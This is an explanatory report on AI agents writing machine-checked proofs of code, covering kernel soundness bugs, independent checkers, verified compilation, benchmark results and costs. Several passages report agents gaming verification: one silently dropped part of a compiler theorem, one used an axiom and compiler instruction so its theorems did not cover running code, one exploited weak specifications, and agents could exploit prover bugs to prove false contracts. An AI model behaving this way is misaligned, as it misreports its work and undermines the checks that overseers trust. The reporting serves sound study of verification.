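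*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To check the tree's definition, the kernel rewrites it with an auxiliary type in place of the list. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the rewriting dropped that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An ill-typed expression there could lead to a proof of "false". Since every statement follows from "false", an agent could have used the bug to prove that any code met any contract.

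The part of Lean that processes ordinary source text does check that position, so an author could reach the bug only by sending the definition straight to the kernel through metaprogramming, which is Lean code that builds definitions and proofs. Authors were therefore unlikely to trigger it by accident, but an agent that writes Lean can write metaprograms too. De Moura rejects suggestions to restrict metaprogramming because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

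On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug worked even against Comparator. This made it more serious than a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol earlier that month. An attacker could use the earlier bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator prevents (Lean's notes on the earlier bug, 2026).

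The developers added the exploit to their tests and made the kernel check these parameters more strictly. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found further mistakes, which the developers also fixed. The immediate danger to a proof gate seems modest. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. But models have become very good at finding such bugs, and a gate is weaker than it appears if it relies on agents not looking for them.

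### Independent checkers

Lean can export a finished proof to a file, and a separately written program can check it again. A false proof then has to get past both programs. Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda handled the nested type correctly, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression that Lean's kernel had failed to inspect. The fix for that bug was already a week old, but Kumar had used an earlier version. The episode supports using a second checker, provided the project keeps it up to date.

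Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed, and that he would rather have smaller kernels. Isabelle and HOL Light construct recursive data types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot create a contradiction. The Lean bug was in the kind of feature that Paulson would keep out of the kernel. But his doubt about independent checkers looks too strong, because de Moura reported two days later that nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found.

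Independent checkers can still fail on the same proof. Lean's later release notes describe another bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. Porting code from one checker to another makes this more likely. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the nested-type bug because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel. Even checkers without bugs can't detect a wrong contract, or a compiler that later mistranslates the proved code.

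If Lean's logic were inconsistent, checkers that implemented it faithfully would all accept false proofs. Such an inconsistency seems unlikely. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to encode standard set theory in the kind of type theory that Lean uses. He also showed how to encode one version of that type theory in set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore probably mean a contradiction in that extended set theory too.

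Since October 2026, Lean has come with con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If that set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of "false", which rules out programming mistakes like the one Kumar exploited.

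A bug in its compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof would probably need matching bugs in two unrelated compilers or runtimes to pass both. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean as well as the official kernel. The checking is still partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof.

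### When somebody says "checked in Lean"

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask before believing that such code shows a theorem to be correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the full list, which in slightly shortened form is:

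1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless author might write

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}.\;\; n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n .$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. No proof of it will compile, so somebody would soon notice. A valid proof of the wrong theorem is harder to spot. Among the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper could easily assume so.

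Even a correct statement can take a long time to check. The theorem statement in Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

Compiling the code can also be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Comparing statements and listing axioms largely answers the third question, and independent checkers help with the fourth.

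The same questions apply to a software project's contract and its proof. But a program, unlike a mathematical theorem, has to run, so the project also has to ask whether the machine code behaves like the function in the proof.

### The buffer overflow beneath lean-zip

Ten agents used Lean to write and verify lean-zip, an implementation of the compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes had a Claude agent search the library for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105.8 million inputs. It found two bugs, both outside the proved code.

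The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store $n$ bytes of data, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes, but it calculated the sum with 64-bit machine integers. For the largest possible $n$,

$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) = 2^{64} + 23 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}} .$$

The runtime then reserved only about 23 bytes and let the program read up to $2^{64} - 1$ bytes into them. An attacker could trigger this with a 156-byte ZIP file that declared a false size for its contents. This is the same kind of overflow as in the obvious averaging function. A verifier that checks machine arithmetic would have caught it, but nobody had verified the runtime. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026.

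The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no theorems. The parser read a size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the size first, so a small file could crash the program if its header listed a size of several exabytes.

The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, which is encouraging, but the theorem is not the only reason. Like any round-trip property, it does not cover the malformed files that the fuzzers also supplied. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors in ordinary Lean code, even without a proof. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence that the output was correct.

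### A verified compiler

Compilation is the layer where a project has the most choice. One option is a compiler with a proof that covers every program it translates. CertiCoq compiles Rocq functions to C or WebAssembly in several stages, and researchers have verified a substantial part of it. The proof that Claude Code wrote in February 2026 covers a stage that gives every intermediate result a name. In loose notation, the averaging function would become

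```
d = b - a
h = d / 2
r = a + h
return r
```

Write $e$ for the source program, $e'$ for its translation, $e \Downarrow v$ for "$e$ finishes with the value $v$", and $v \approx v'$ for "$v'$ represents $v$". The theorem for whole programs is then

$$\forall v.\;\; e \Downarrow v \;\Rightarrow\; \exists v'.\; e' \Downarrow v' \wedge v \approx v' .$$

The compiler's correctness proof covers only programs that finish. As *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* explains, the usual way to cover the others is to show that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the source. That is false for this compiler, because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two after translation. The AI agent found this counterexample itself, but at one point it had dropped the step count from the theorem without reporting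 the difficulty. The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem.

This gap should matter little for complete programs written in Rocq, because Rocq accepts only functions that terminate. The relation $\approx$ also treats any two functions as matching, so if a program's result is a function, the whole-program theorem gives no guarantee about what that function does.

Users of CertiCoq still have to trust its unverified stages. They also have to trust the compiler that turns the resulting C into machine code, unless that compiler is verified, as CompCert is.

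### Checking each translation

A project can also keep an ordinary compiler and check the changes it makes to the code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that does this for LLVM, the framework behind many modern compilers. Given a piece of code before and after an optimisation, Trivet has GPT-5.5 try to fill the gaps in a Lean proof that the change is correct and, at the same time, look for an input that shows the change is wrong. Lean's kernel checks whichever result comes first.

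A change is correct if the new code returns the same result as the old code wherever the old result was well defined. Where the old code had undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, the new code may do anything. The check is therefore most useful for code already proved free of run-time errors.

In one of their examples, the original code computes $\lfloor n/a \rfloor$, then repeatedly subtracts $b$ from the result and counts the subtractions. The optimised code divides $n$ by $ab$ once. Let $x$ be the amount left and $q$ the count so far. The proof uses the invariant

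$$q + \lfloor x/b \rfloor = \lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor .$$

The equation $q + \lfloor x/b \rfloor = \lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor$ holds at the start, when $q = 0$ and $x = \lfloor n/a \rfloor$. Each pass through the loop subtracts $b$ from $x$, which lowers $\lfloor x/b \rfloor$ by one, and adds one to $q$, so the sum stays the same. The loop ends when $x < b$, which makes the second term zero and leaves $q = \lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor$. This proof covers any number of passes, whereas the established checker Alive2 follows a loop only up to a fixed number.

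Trivet proved all 74 valid changes in a test set of 148 and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Of 30 valid changes without loops and with fixed integer sizes, Trivet proved all and Alive2 proved 20. But Liao and colleagues had chosen half of those 30 because Alive2 could not finish them in ten seconds. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per change, while Trivet averaged about eight minutes.

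Trivet is too slow to check every optimisation in an ordinary build. It looks more useful for checking a general rule before a compiler adopts it, since some of its proofs cover every permitted integer size at once. It does not yet handle memory operations, floating-point arithmetic or most loops. A project would also have to trust Trivet's formal model of LLVM's intermediate language and the later steps that turn that language into machine code.

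### Proving the machine code

The most direct method is to prove the compiled program itself correct. Necula's proof-carrying code did this for compliance with a safety policy, and Anthropic and the company Theorem have since produced proofs of compiled code. For the averaging function, the theorem would be that if two registers hold $a$ and $b$ with $a \le b$ when the function starts, then the result register holds $\lfloor (a+b)/2 \rfloor$ when it returns, and the function has not changed any memory that belongs to its caller.

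If the proof is about the compiled code, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because a mistranslation would make the proof fail. The proof relies instead on a formal model of the processor's instructions, like the one Fang and Xiong's agents wrote for JALR. The contract also becomes harder to read, and recompiling with different settings can require a new proof.

| Method | What one proof covers | What remains trusted between source and machine code |
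|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every program the compiler translates, within the limits of the theorem | Unverified stages and the models of the source and target languages |
| Checking each translation | One change to the code, or one general rule | The model of the compiler's intermediate language and every step that nobody checked |
| Proving the machine code | One compiled program | The model of the processor's instructions |

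All three methods still depend on the prover, the operating system and the hardware. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that formal proofs did not protect anyone from Spectre and Meltdown, because processors did not behave as modeled. These attacks, which became public in 2018, exploit the way a processor executes instructions before determining whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can use them to recover secret data. A proof that a program never reads out of bounds normally covers only the reads that the program is supposed to make. A more detailed model can include reads whose results are discarded, but the proof then depends on the chip matching that model.

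## How often agents produce code that a prover accepts

A proof gate blocks every change for which the agent fails to find a proof. How often that happens depends on how much the agent has to write. In some experiments, the agent is given the code and the specification and writes only the proof. In others, it is given the specification and writes the code and the proof, and in a few it writes all three.

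Success rates don't follow the tasks' apparent order of difficulty. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set two of the tasks on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs that people had already verified. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 95.4% of the test programs when it was given the code and only had to restore the missing invariants and other hints, and on 97.6% when it had to write the code as well. Much smaller models that they trained for each task scored 76.7% and 88.7%, respectively. A likely reason is that an agent writing its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove, whereas somebody else's code may need an awkward invariant.

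Acceptance means even less when the agent can write or change the specification, because the success rate then has no fixed meaning. Every file that Codex and Claude Code produced for VeriBench compiled, but their theorems rarely resembled an expert's. In SPDDwL, the agents chose the theorems they proved.

### The vericoding benchmark and its rerun

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the word "vericoding" for writing verified code from a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Many are machine translations of the same tasks. Each of the nine models tested had five attempts on most tasks and saw the prover's error messages after each failure.

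| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The last column is the most relevant one for a project that runs one agent, although people usually quote the higher figures. Results differ between languages even on tasks from a single source, where GPT-5 solved 76% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 14% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder because the agent has to deal with machine integers that can overflow, and that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. They also inspected a sample of the accepted solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

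These rates are now out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, taken from the three sources with the best specifications. Under the original procedure, with the model's reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let the model reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten calls to the model per task and 95.0% with 50.

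The first jump didn't come from more attempts at the proof. In ten calls, GPT-5.4 submitted code to Lean about 3.5 times on average, fewer than the five submissions the original procedure allowed, and spent the other calls searching. Yao changed three things at once, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

GPT-5.4 solved far more of the hardest tasks, 62 problems about arithmetic on very large numbers, when it was allowed more calls. It had solved 12 after ten calls, 20 after 20, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. With a limit of 20 calls, two thirds of the problems would have seemed out of reach. Extra calls did little for GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, which had solved eight problems after ten calls and 11 after 50.

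### Accepted proofs and usable programs

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that alternates between writing a Dafny file and reading the verifier's error messages, and keeps notes on what it has learned from failed attempts. On all 782 programs in DafnyBench, with the code supplied, it completed 725 (92.7%) using Gemini 3.1 Pro and at most 20 attempts. The same model completed 68.5% in a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 68.5% chance on every program, three attempts would complete about 97%. The actual completion rate rose quickly for about five attempts and then flattened, so some programs were much harder for this agent than the average suggests.

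Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny and asked for code as well as proofs. AxDafny solved 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 in one attempt. It solved 75% of the easy problems but only 28% of the hard ones. The drop from 92.7% is a poor measure of how much difficulty writing code adds, because contest problems are also harder than most problems in DafnyBench.

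The researchers then compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only 38 of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python causes some of the slowness, but the specifications also set no limit on running time, so agents could pass verification with slow algorithms that were easier to prove correct.

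Ma and colleagues found a different gap between acceptance and usefulness. They gave an agent real bug reports from Python projects and asked it for a patch to the project and a separate, verified Python program that modelled the required behaviour. Before training on this combined task, the agent verified the separate program in 84.4% of cases, but its patch passed the project's hidden tests in only 62.4%. In at least 22% of cases, the agent produced a valid proof but a patch that didn't work. This was possible because the proof covered only the separate program, and nothing forced the patch to match it.

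In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues tested combinations of 2025 agents and models on 849 proof tasks. The tasks came from eight Rust systems projects that experts had verified in Verus. The best combination completed over 80% of them, and over 90% of a separate set of proofs that the experts had not yet finished. The second result is closer to what an agent must do to pass a gate, because the agent could not have seen a finished proof.

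### Whole repositories

A commit has to fit the rest of its repository, but most benchmarks don't test this. *Vero*, from August 2026, contains 43 Lean repositories, translated from 30 Python libraries and 13 projects that people had verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. Together they have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. Depending on the mode, the agent either receives working implementations and writes only the proofs, or writes both. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since the code may violate any that are left unproved.

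Limiting edits to marked regions and allowing only standard axioms did not prevent cheating. In one submission for a shortest-path library, the agent used a permitted axiom to define the function in the theorems as "whatever cost the specification asks for". It then instructed the compiler to run an ordinary algorithm instead. The theorems were true by definition and did not apply to the code that would run. That code happened to be correct, and its output matched the reference on 20,440 generated graphs, so comparing outputs would not have exposed the trick. The grader now rejects this compiler instruction wherever an agent writes an implementation.

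*Vero* also lets an agent prove that the specification is at fault. Each specification $S$ is a statement about an arbitrary set of implementations $f$, so the agent can try to prove that none satisfies it, or that two specifications contradict each other:

$$\neg \exists f.\; S(f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg \exists f.\; S_1(f) \wedge S_2(f).$$

An agent that is given the implementation can instead prove that the code violates a specification. For example, one specification for a decoder of Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, required it to treat "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character whose code falls between those of "9" and "A", which includes "=". GPT-5.5 proved that the two specifications conflict, which human reviewers had missed. Through audits of this kind, the researchers found 38 faulty specifications in nine of the repositories and repaired them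 all before the main evaluation. The method can't find a specification that is merely too weak, because some implementation will satisfy it.

Each agent had 90 minutes per repository:

| Agent | Solved when writing code and proofs | Solved when writing only proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
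| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

When writing code and proofs, the strongest agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. A repository has about 63 specifications on average. If each one had an independent 87.3% chance, the agent would complete such a repository with probability

$$0.873^{63} \approx 0.0002 ,$$

and would have finished hardly any. It finished 27 because its failures were concentrated in the others. Ten repositories defeated every agent in both modes, and they contain all 219 specifications that no agent ever proved.

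### Why invariants defeated the agents

Every agent, in both modes, proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications for a smart contract called `piggybank` and failed to prove the other six. Each of the 17 describes a single call, for example that inserting a negative amount fails, and an agent can prove it by working through the cases in the code. The six are harder because they describe every state that the blockchain can reach through any sequence of calls.

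One of the six requires the contract's recorded balance to equal its balance on the blockchain whenever the contract has no outgoing actions waiting. To prove this by induction, the agent must show that each step preserves the property. But a step can start from a state in which an action is waiting, where the specification doesn't constrain the balances. The agent has to find a stronger invariant that also covers those states, because rewriting the proof of the original statement will not help.

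Agents did sometimes find such an invariant. In a repository for a deposit contract, one specification requires that depositing a batch of values have the same effect as depositing them one at a time. Direct induction fails because the proof also requires showing that each intermediate state is valid. GPT-5.5 instead proved a single statement that the intermediate state is valid, that it contains the right values, and that three other parts of it have not changed. It proved all 79 of the repository's specifications, and its proofs included 99 lemmas of its own.

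Most of the solved repositories had a similar structure, with lemmas that several proofs shared. Runs also failed more often on specifications that needed long chains of lemmas. *Vero* counted the layers of lemmas that each specification had needed in one of GPT-5.5's successful runs, then checked how the other runs had done on the same specifications. When those runs had to write the code as well as the proofs, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that had needed no extra lemma but only 50.6% of those that had needed at least four layers.

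The paper describes many of the remaining failures as involving cross-module invariants, but a reference to another module made little difference by itself. Failure rates rose by about 12 percentage points when a specification called the same function repeatedly, and by about 15 when it used a definition supplied with the repository. A gate is therefore likely to block small changes that affect a property of the whole system more often than small changes that only touch several files.

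### When the agent can choose the code

Agents benefited most from choosing their own implementation when the reference algorithm was complicated. One repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference implementation, the Hungarian algorithm, takes 409 lines and is hard to reason about. Every agent that had to prove it correct proved only 12 of the 19 specifications. When agents could write their own code, three of the four wrote a program that tries every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. This made the remaining seven specifications much easier to prove, and all three agents completed the repository. But with 20 workers there are $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ assignments, which would take about 77 years to check at a billion per second.

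Letting agents write the code also created new ways to fail. In 13 cases across all agents and repositories, an agent solved a repository only when it could write the code, and in 17 cases only when the code was supplied. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a compression library when it had the reference code. When it had to write the code, it left three functions empty, the repository didn't build, and it scored zero.

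Agents also rarely went back to their code when they got stuck on a proof. In a library for polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote a helper function that differed in form from the one in the specification, then tried in 16 files to prove that the two always agreed. It could have removed the problem by changing its function to match. A harness could prompt the agent to reconsider the code after several failed attempts to prove the same lemma, much as SPDDwL does after a fixed number of failed repairs.

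Current agents could score higher than 27 repositories. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out, and most of the specifications they left unproved had no attempted proof. The evaluation also did not include Claude Fable 5. CryptoProver used that model, with far more time, to complete the proofs for a whole cryptographic library.

### Lemmas that experts have already stated

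Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, report that their system, Aria, proved every target lemma. Aria gives Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and returns the prover's errors until the proof passes, with up to 30 retries. It proved all 4,257 target lemmas in the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and all 217 in a set of proofs about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a Rocq library about regular languages, of which an earlier system had proved about one in eight, and 72 in an unfinished Lean version of Iris. For the Iris core, 79% of the proofs passed on the first attempt, and the most retries any lemma needed was 28.

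Iris is at least as difficult as most of the code in *Vero*, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the task. For each lemma, Aria's agent received a statement formulated by experts, in a file with the definitions and earlier lemmas it could build on. The experts had divided the argument into steps, and every target in Rocq already had a human proof. *Vero*'s agents had to find the steps themselves. Aria's results suggest that smaller steps help. The 72 Lean lemmas correspond to 49 larger ones in Rocq, and the first-attempt success rate was 90% in Lean and 76% in Rocq, though the change of prover may account for part of that difference.

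Retries don't fully make up for a weaker model here either. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also proved all 40 lemmas with short proofs, but took about seven times as long. It often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus 4.7 could produce proofs of more than 200 lines.

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce et al., November 2026) reports a much lower success rate on proof obligations that tools had generated from C programs. Its agent succeeded on 60% of 280 obligations, compared with 47% for the best earlier system. The agent explains its reasoning before each action, and it can inspect earlier states of a proof and replace only the part that failed.

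One obligation concerns an array whose elements before position $i$ are known to fit in 32 bits. The agent has to prove the same for the element at position $j$, where $j \le i$. Its first proof failed because the known fact requires $j < i$. The agent then kept the opening of the proof and split the rest into the cases $j < i$ and $j = i$. The earlier system also made this split but failed on the second case because it did not expand a definition that would have made the goal match a known fact.

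The agent proved 60% of the 280 obligations, but its success rate on the provable ones may be higher. Afonso and colleagues chose 200 of the 280 because they were the largest in a benchmark that has no reference proofs. Earlier systems had proved only 88 of those 200, and some of the rest may be false. By contrast, nearly all of Aria's targets were known to be provable, so a perfect score was at least possible.

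### Familiar proofs and selected tasks

A model may have seen some of these proofs in training. DafnyBench drew on public repositories, and the Rocq proofs of Iris have been public for years. Kan and colleagues blocked their agent's access to the network and version history, which kept it from looking up proofs, but it could still have reproduced proofs from its training data. They argue that it did not, because its proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. This is only moderate evidence, since a model can reuse the idea of a memorized proof and write it differently. Their Lean lemmas are a better test because no Lean proofs of them existed, although Rocq proofs did. *Vero*'s repositories also had no public Lean proofs, but the algorithms and some of the original proofs were available in other languages.

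Familiarity is less of a problem for a gate than for a benchmark, because a remembered proof is still valid and much everyday code resembles code that a model has seen. It does matter when a project wants to predict how agents will do on its own unusual code, where they will have less to remember.

Most benchmarks also keep only tasks that somebody has already solved, so a failure means that the agent missed a proof that exists. For a gate, that would be a false rejection. In ordinary development, some of the submitted code is wrong and cannot be proved correct. The gate should block that code, so a project can see more rejections than a benchmark would predict even when the gate is working as intended.

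Weak specifications, by contrast, inflate scores. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write verified Dafny code, and its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then found that the model had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its work after seeing the verifier's errors, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

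## What it costs to obtain a proof

Yao's rerun of the vericoding benchmark showed that a project can often raise its success rate by paying for more calls to the model. Model fees are the easiest cost to measure, but they can be a small part of the total.

### What goes into the price

Providers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. An agent uses tokens to read files and error messages as well as to write proofs, including failed attempts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an extreme case, the largest Lean proof ever built. The agents produced about six billion output tokens for 13 million lines of Lean. At a hypothetical $20 per million output tokens, that would cost $120,000, not including the text the agents read.

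Every attempt also requires running the prover, and on a large project these runs take a lot of computing power. The Fermat agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept theorem statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean could compile them faster.

Proofs also take time. Dozens of agents working in parallel finished the Fermat proof in 11 days, but parallel work doesn't reduce the number of tokens, and in the early attempts the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. If code can't be committed until its proof is finished, a slow proof also delays every other change that builds on that code.

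Obtaining a proof also takes people's time. Somebody has to write the specification, or at least read and approve it. Somebody may also have to supervise the agent. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed a "project manager".

Simplifying code to make it provable can also make the finished program slower, though this isn't inevitable. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) compares verified Rust code with the original C in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The verified SHA-3 hash function is 8% faster than the C. The verified SHA-2 is about 40% slower, because the C version uses the processor's vector instructions.

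Leaving running speed aside, the price of one proof is roughly

$$C = T + M + w\,(h + r) + D ,$$

where $T$ is the cost of tokens, $M$ the cost of machines for the prover, $h$ the hours of supervision, $r$ the hours spent on writing and reviewing the specification, $w$ the cost of an hour of skilled work, and $D$ the cost of the delay.

### When a proof is worth its price

*AI could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) gives the usual test, which is that verification pays once a proof costs less than the bugs it would prevent. Let $p$ be the probability that the code contains a defect that the contract rules out and that tests and reviewers would miss. Let $L$ be the average loss from such a defect. The proof is worth buying if

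$$C < p \, L .$$

Suppose an agent writes a function that reads invoices uploaded by customers. All the numbers here are invented. The proof costs $60 for tokens, $20 for machines and $20 for the delay. Supervision takes three hours and the specification six, at $100 an hour, which brings the total to $1,000. If there is a 2% chance of a defect that would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so the proof is worth buying. It would not be worth buying if the chance were below 1%.

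If tokens were free, the price would fall only to $940. Dropping the hand-written specification saves far more. If the project proves only the absence of run-time errors, the verifier generates the obligations itself and the price falls to $400. But if run-time errors account for a quarter of the likely defects, the proof also prevents less expected loss, $500, so it is only just worth buying. This helps to explain why so many projects prove only the absence of run-time errors.

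Whether a proof is worth buying also depends on who pays for the defect. If customers bear nine tenths of the loss, the developer's expected loss is $200, and neither proof is worth its price to the developer. Kleppmann gave this explanation for why proofs stayed rare, and cheaper tokens don't change who bears the loss.

Nobody knows $p$ and $L$ well. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, a vendor's own case for verification, starts from total losses of about $3.5 billion across the cryptocurrency industry in 2025. It assumes that 15% to 20% of this, roughly $500 million to $700 million, came from failures in code. That figure can help an industry decide whether to invest in tools, but a single project needs to know its own share of the loss, counting only the part that its contracts would have prevented.

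The benefit can be larger than $pL$, because formalising code exposes bugs before any proof is finished. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of parallel operations). Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model can later serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

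With a gate, a project pays to seek a proof for every change, including changes whose defects would cost almost nothing. It can limit the expense by requiring proofs only in directories where a defect would be costly. Failure is also more expensive with a gate, because if the agent finds no proof, the project has paid for the attempts and still cannot merge the change.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

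Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far to make proofs easier to obtain. In this collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project avoided most of the specification work.

All of these libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a library. Anthropic and Theorem converted such tests automatically into formal specifications. If $\text{run}(x)$ is a run of the compiled test on input $x$, each theorem has the form

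$$\forall x.\;\; \text{size}(x) < 64 \text{ MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(x) \text{ exits normally}.$$

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude proved a normal exit for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test enters a library. A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion.

The fuzzers tried a nine-digit number of inputs on lean-zip, but the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

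The theorems are about compiled programs, so nobody had to rewrite a library in a language built for verification. The machine model covers RISC-V instructions and the parts of Linux that the programs use. Anthropic and Theorem linked the libraries against musl, a small version of the standard C library.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles puts the project's output at a billion lines, which may include attempts that the final proofs don't use. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of C, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the same amount of source code. They also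 establish less, because seL4's proof covers functional correctness. At human rates, proofs of this length would have been unaffordable.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed in 123 libraries, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The average was more than one bug per library, so the probability $p$ is evidently not small for code of this kind, even after fuzzing. The count doesn't show how much harm the bugs would have done, since many crashes are harmless and a few are disastrous.

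Two further results in the project required proper specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard implementation. No prover can check that description against CPython itself, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both. They agreed on 99.95%, and according to OpenNET the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

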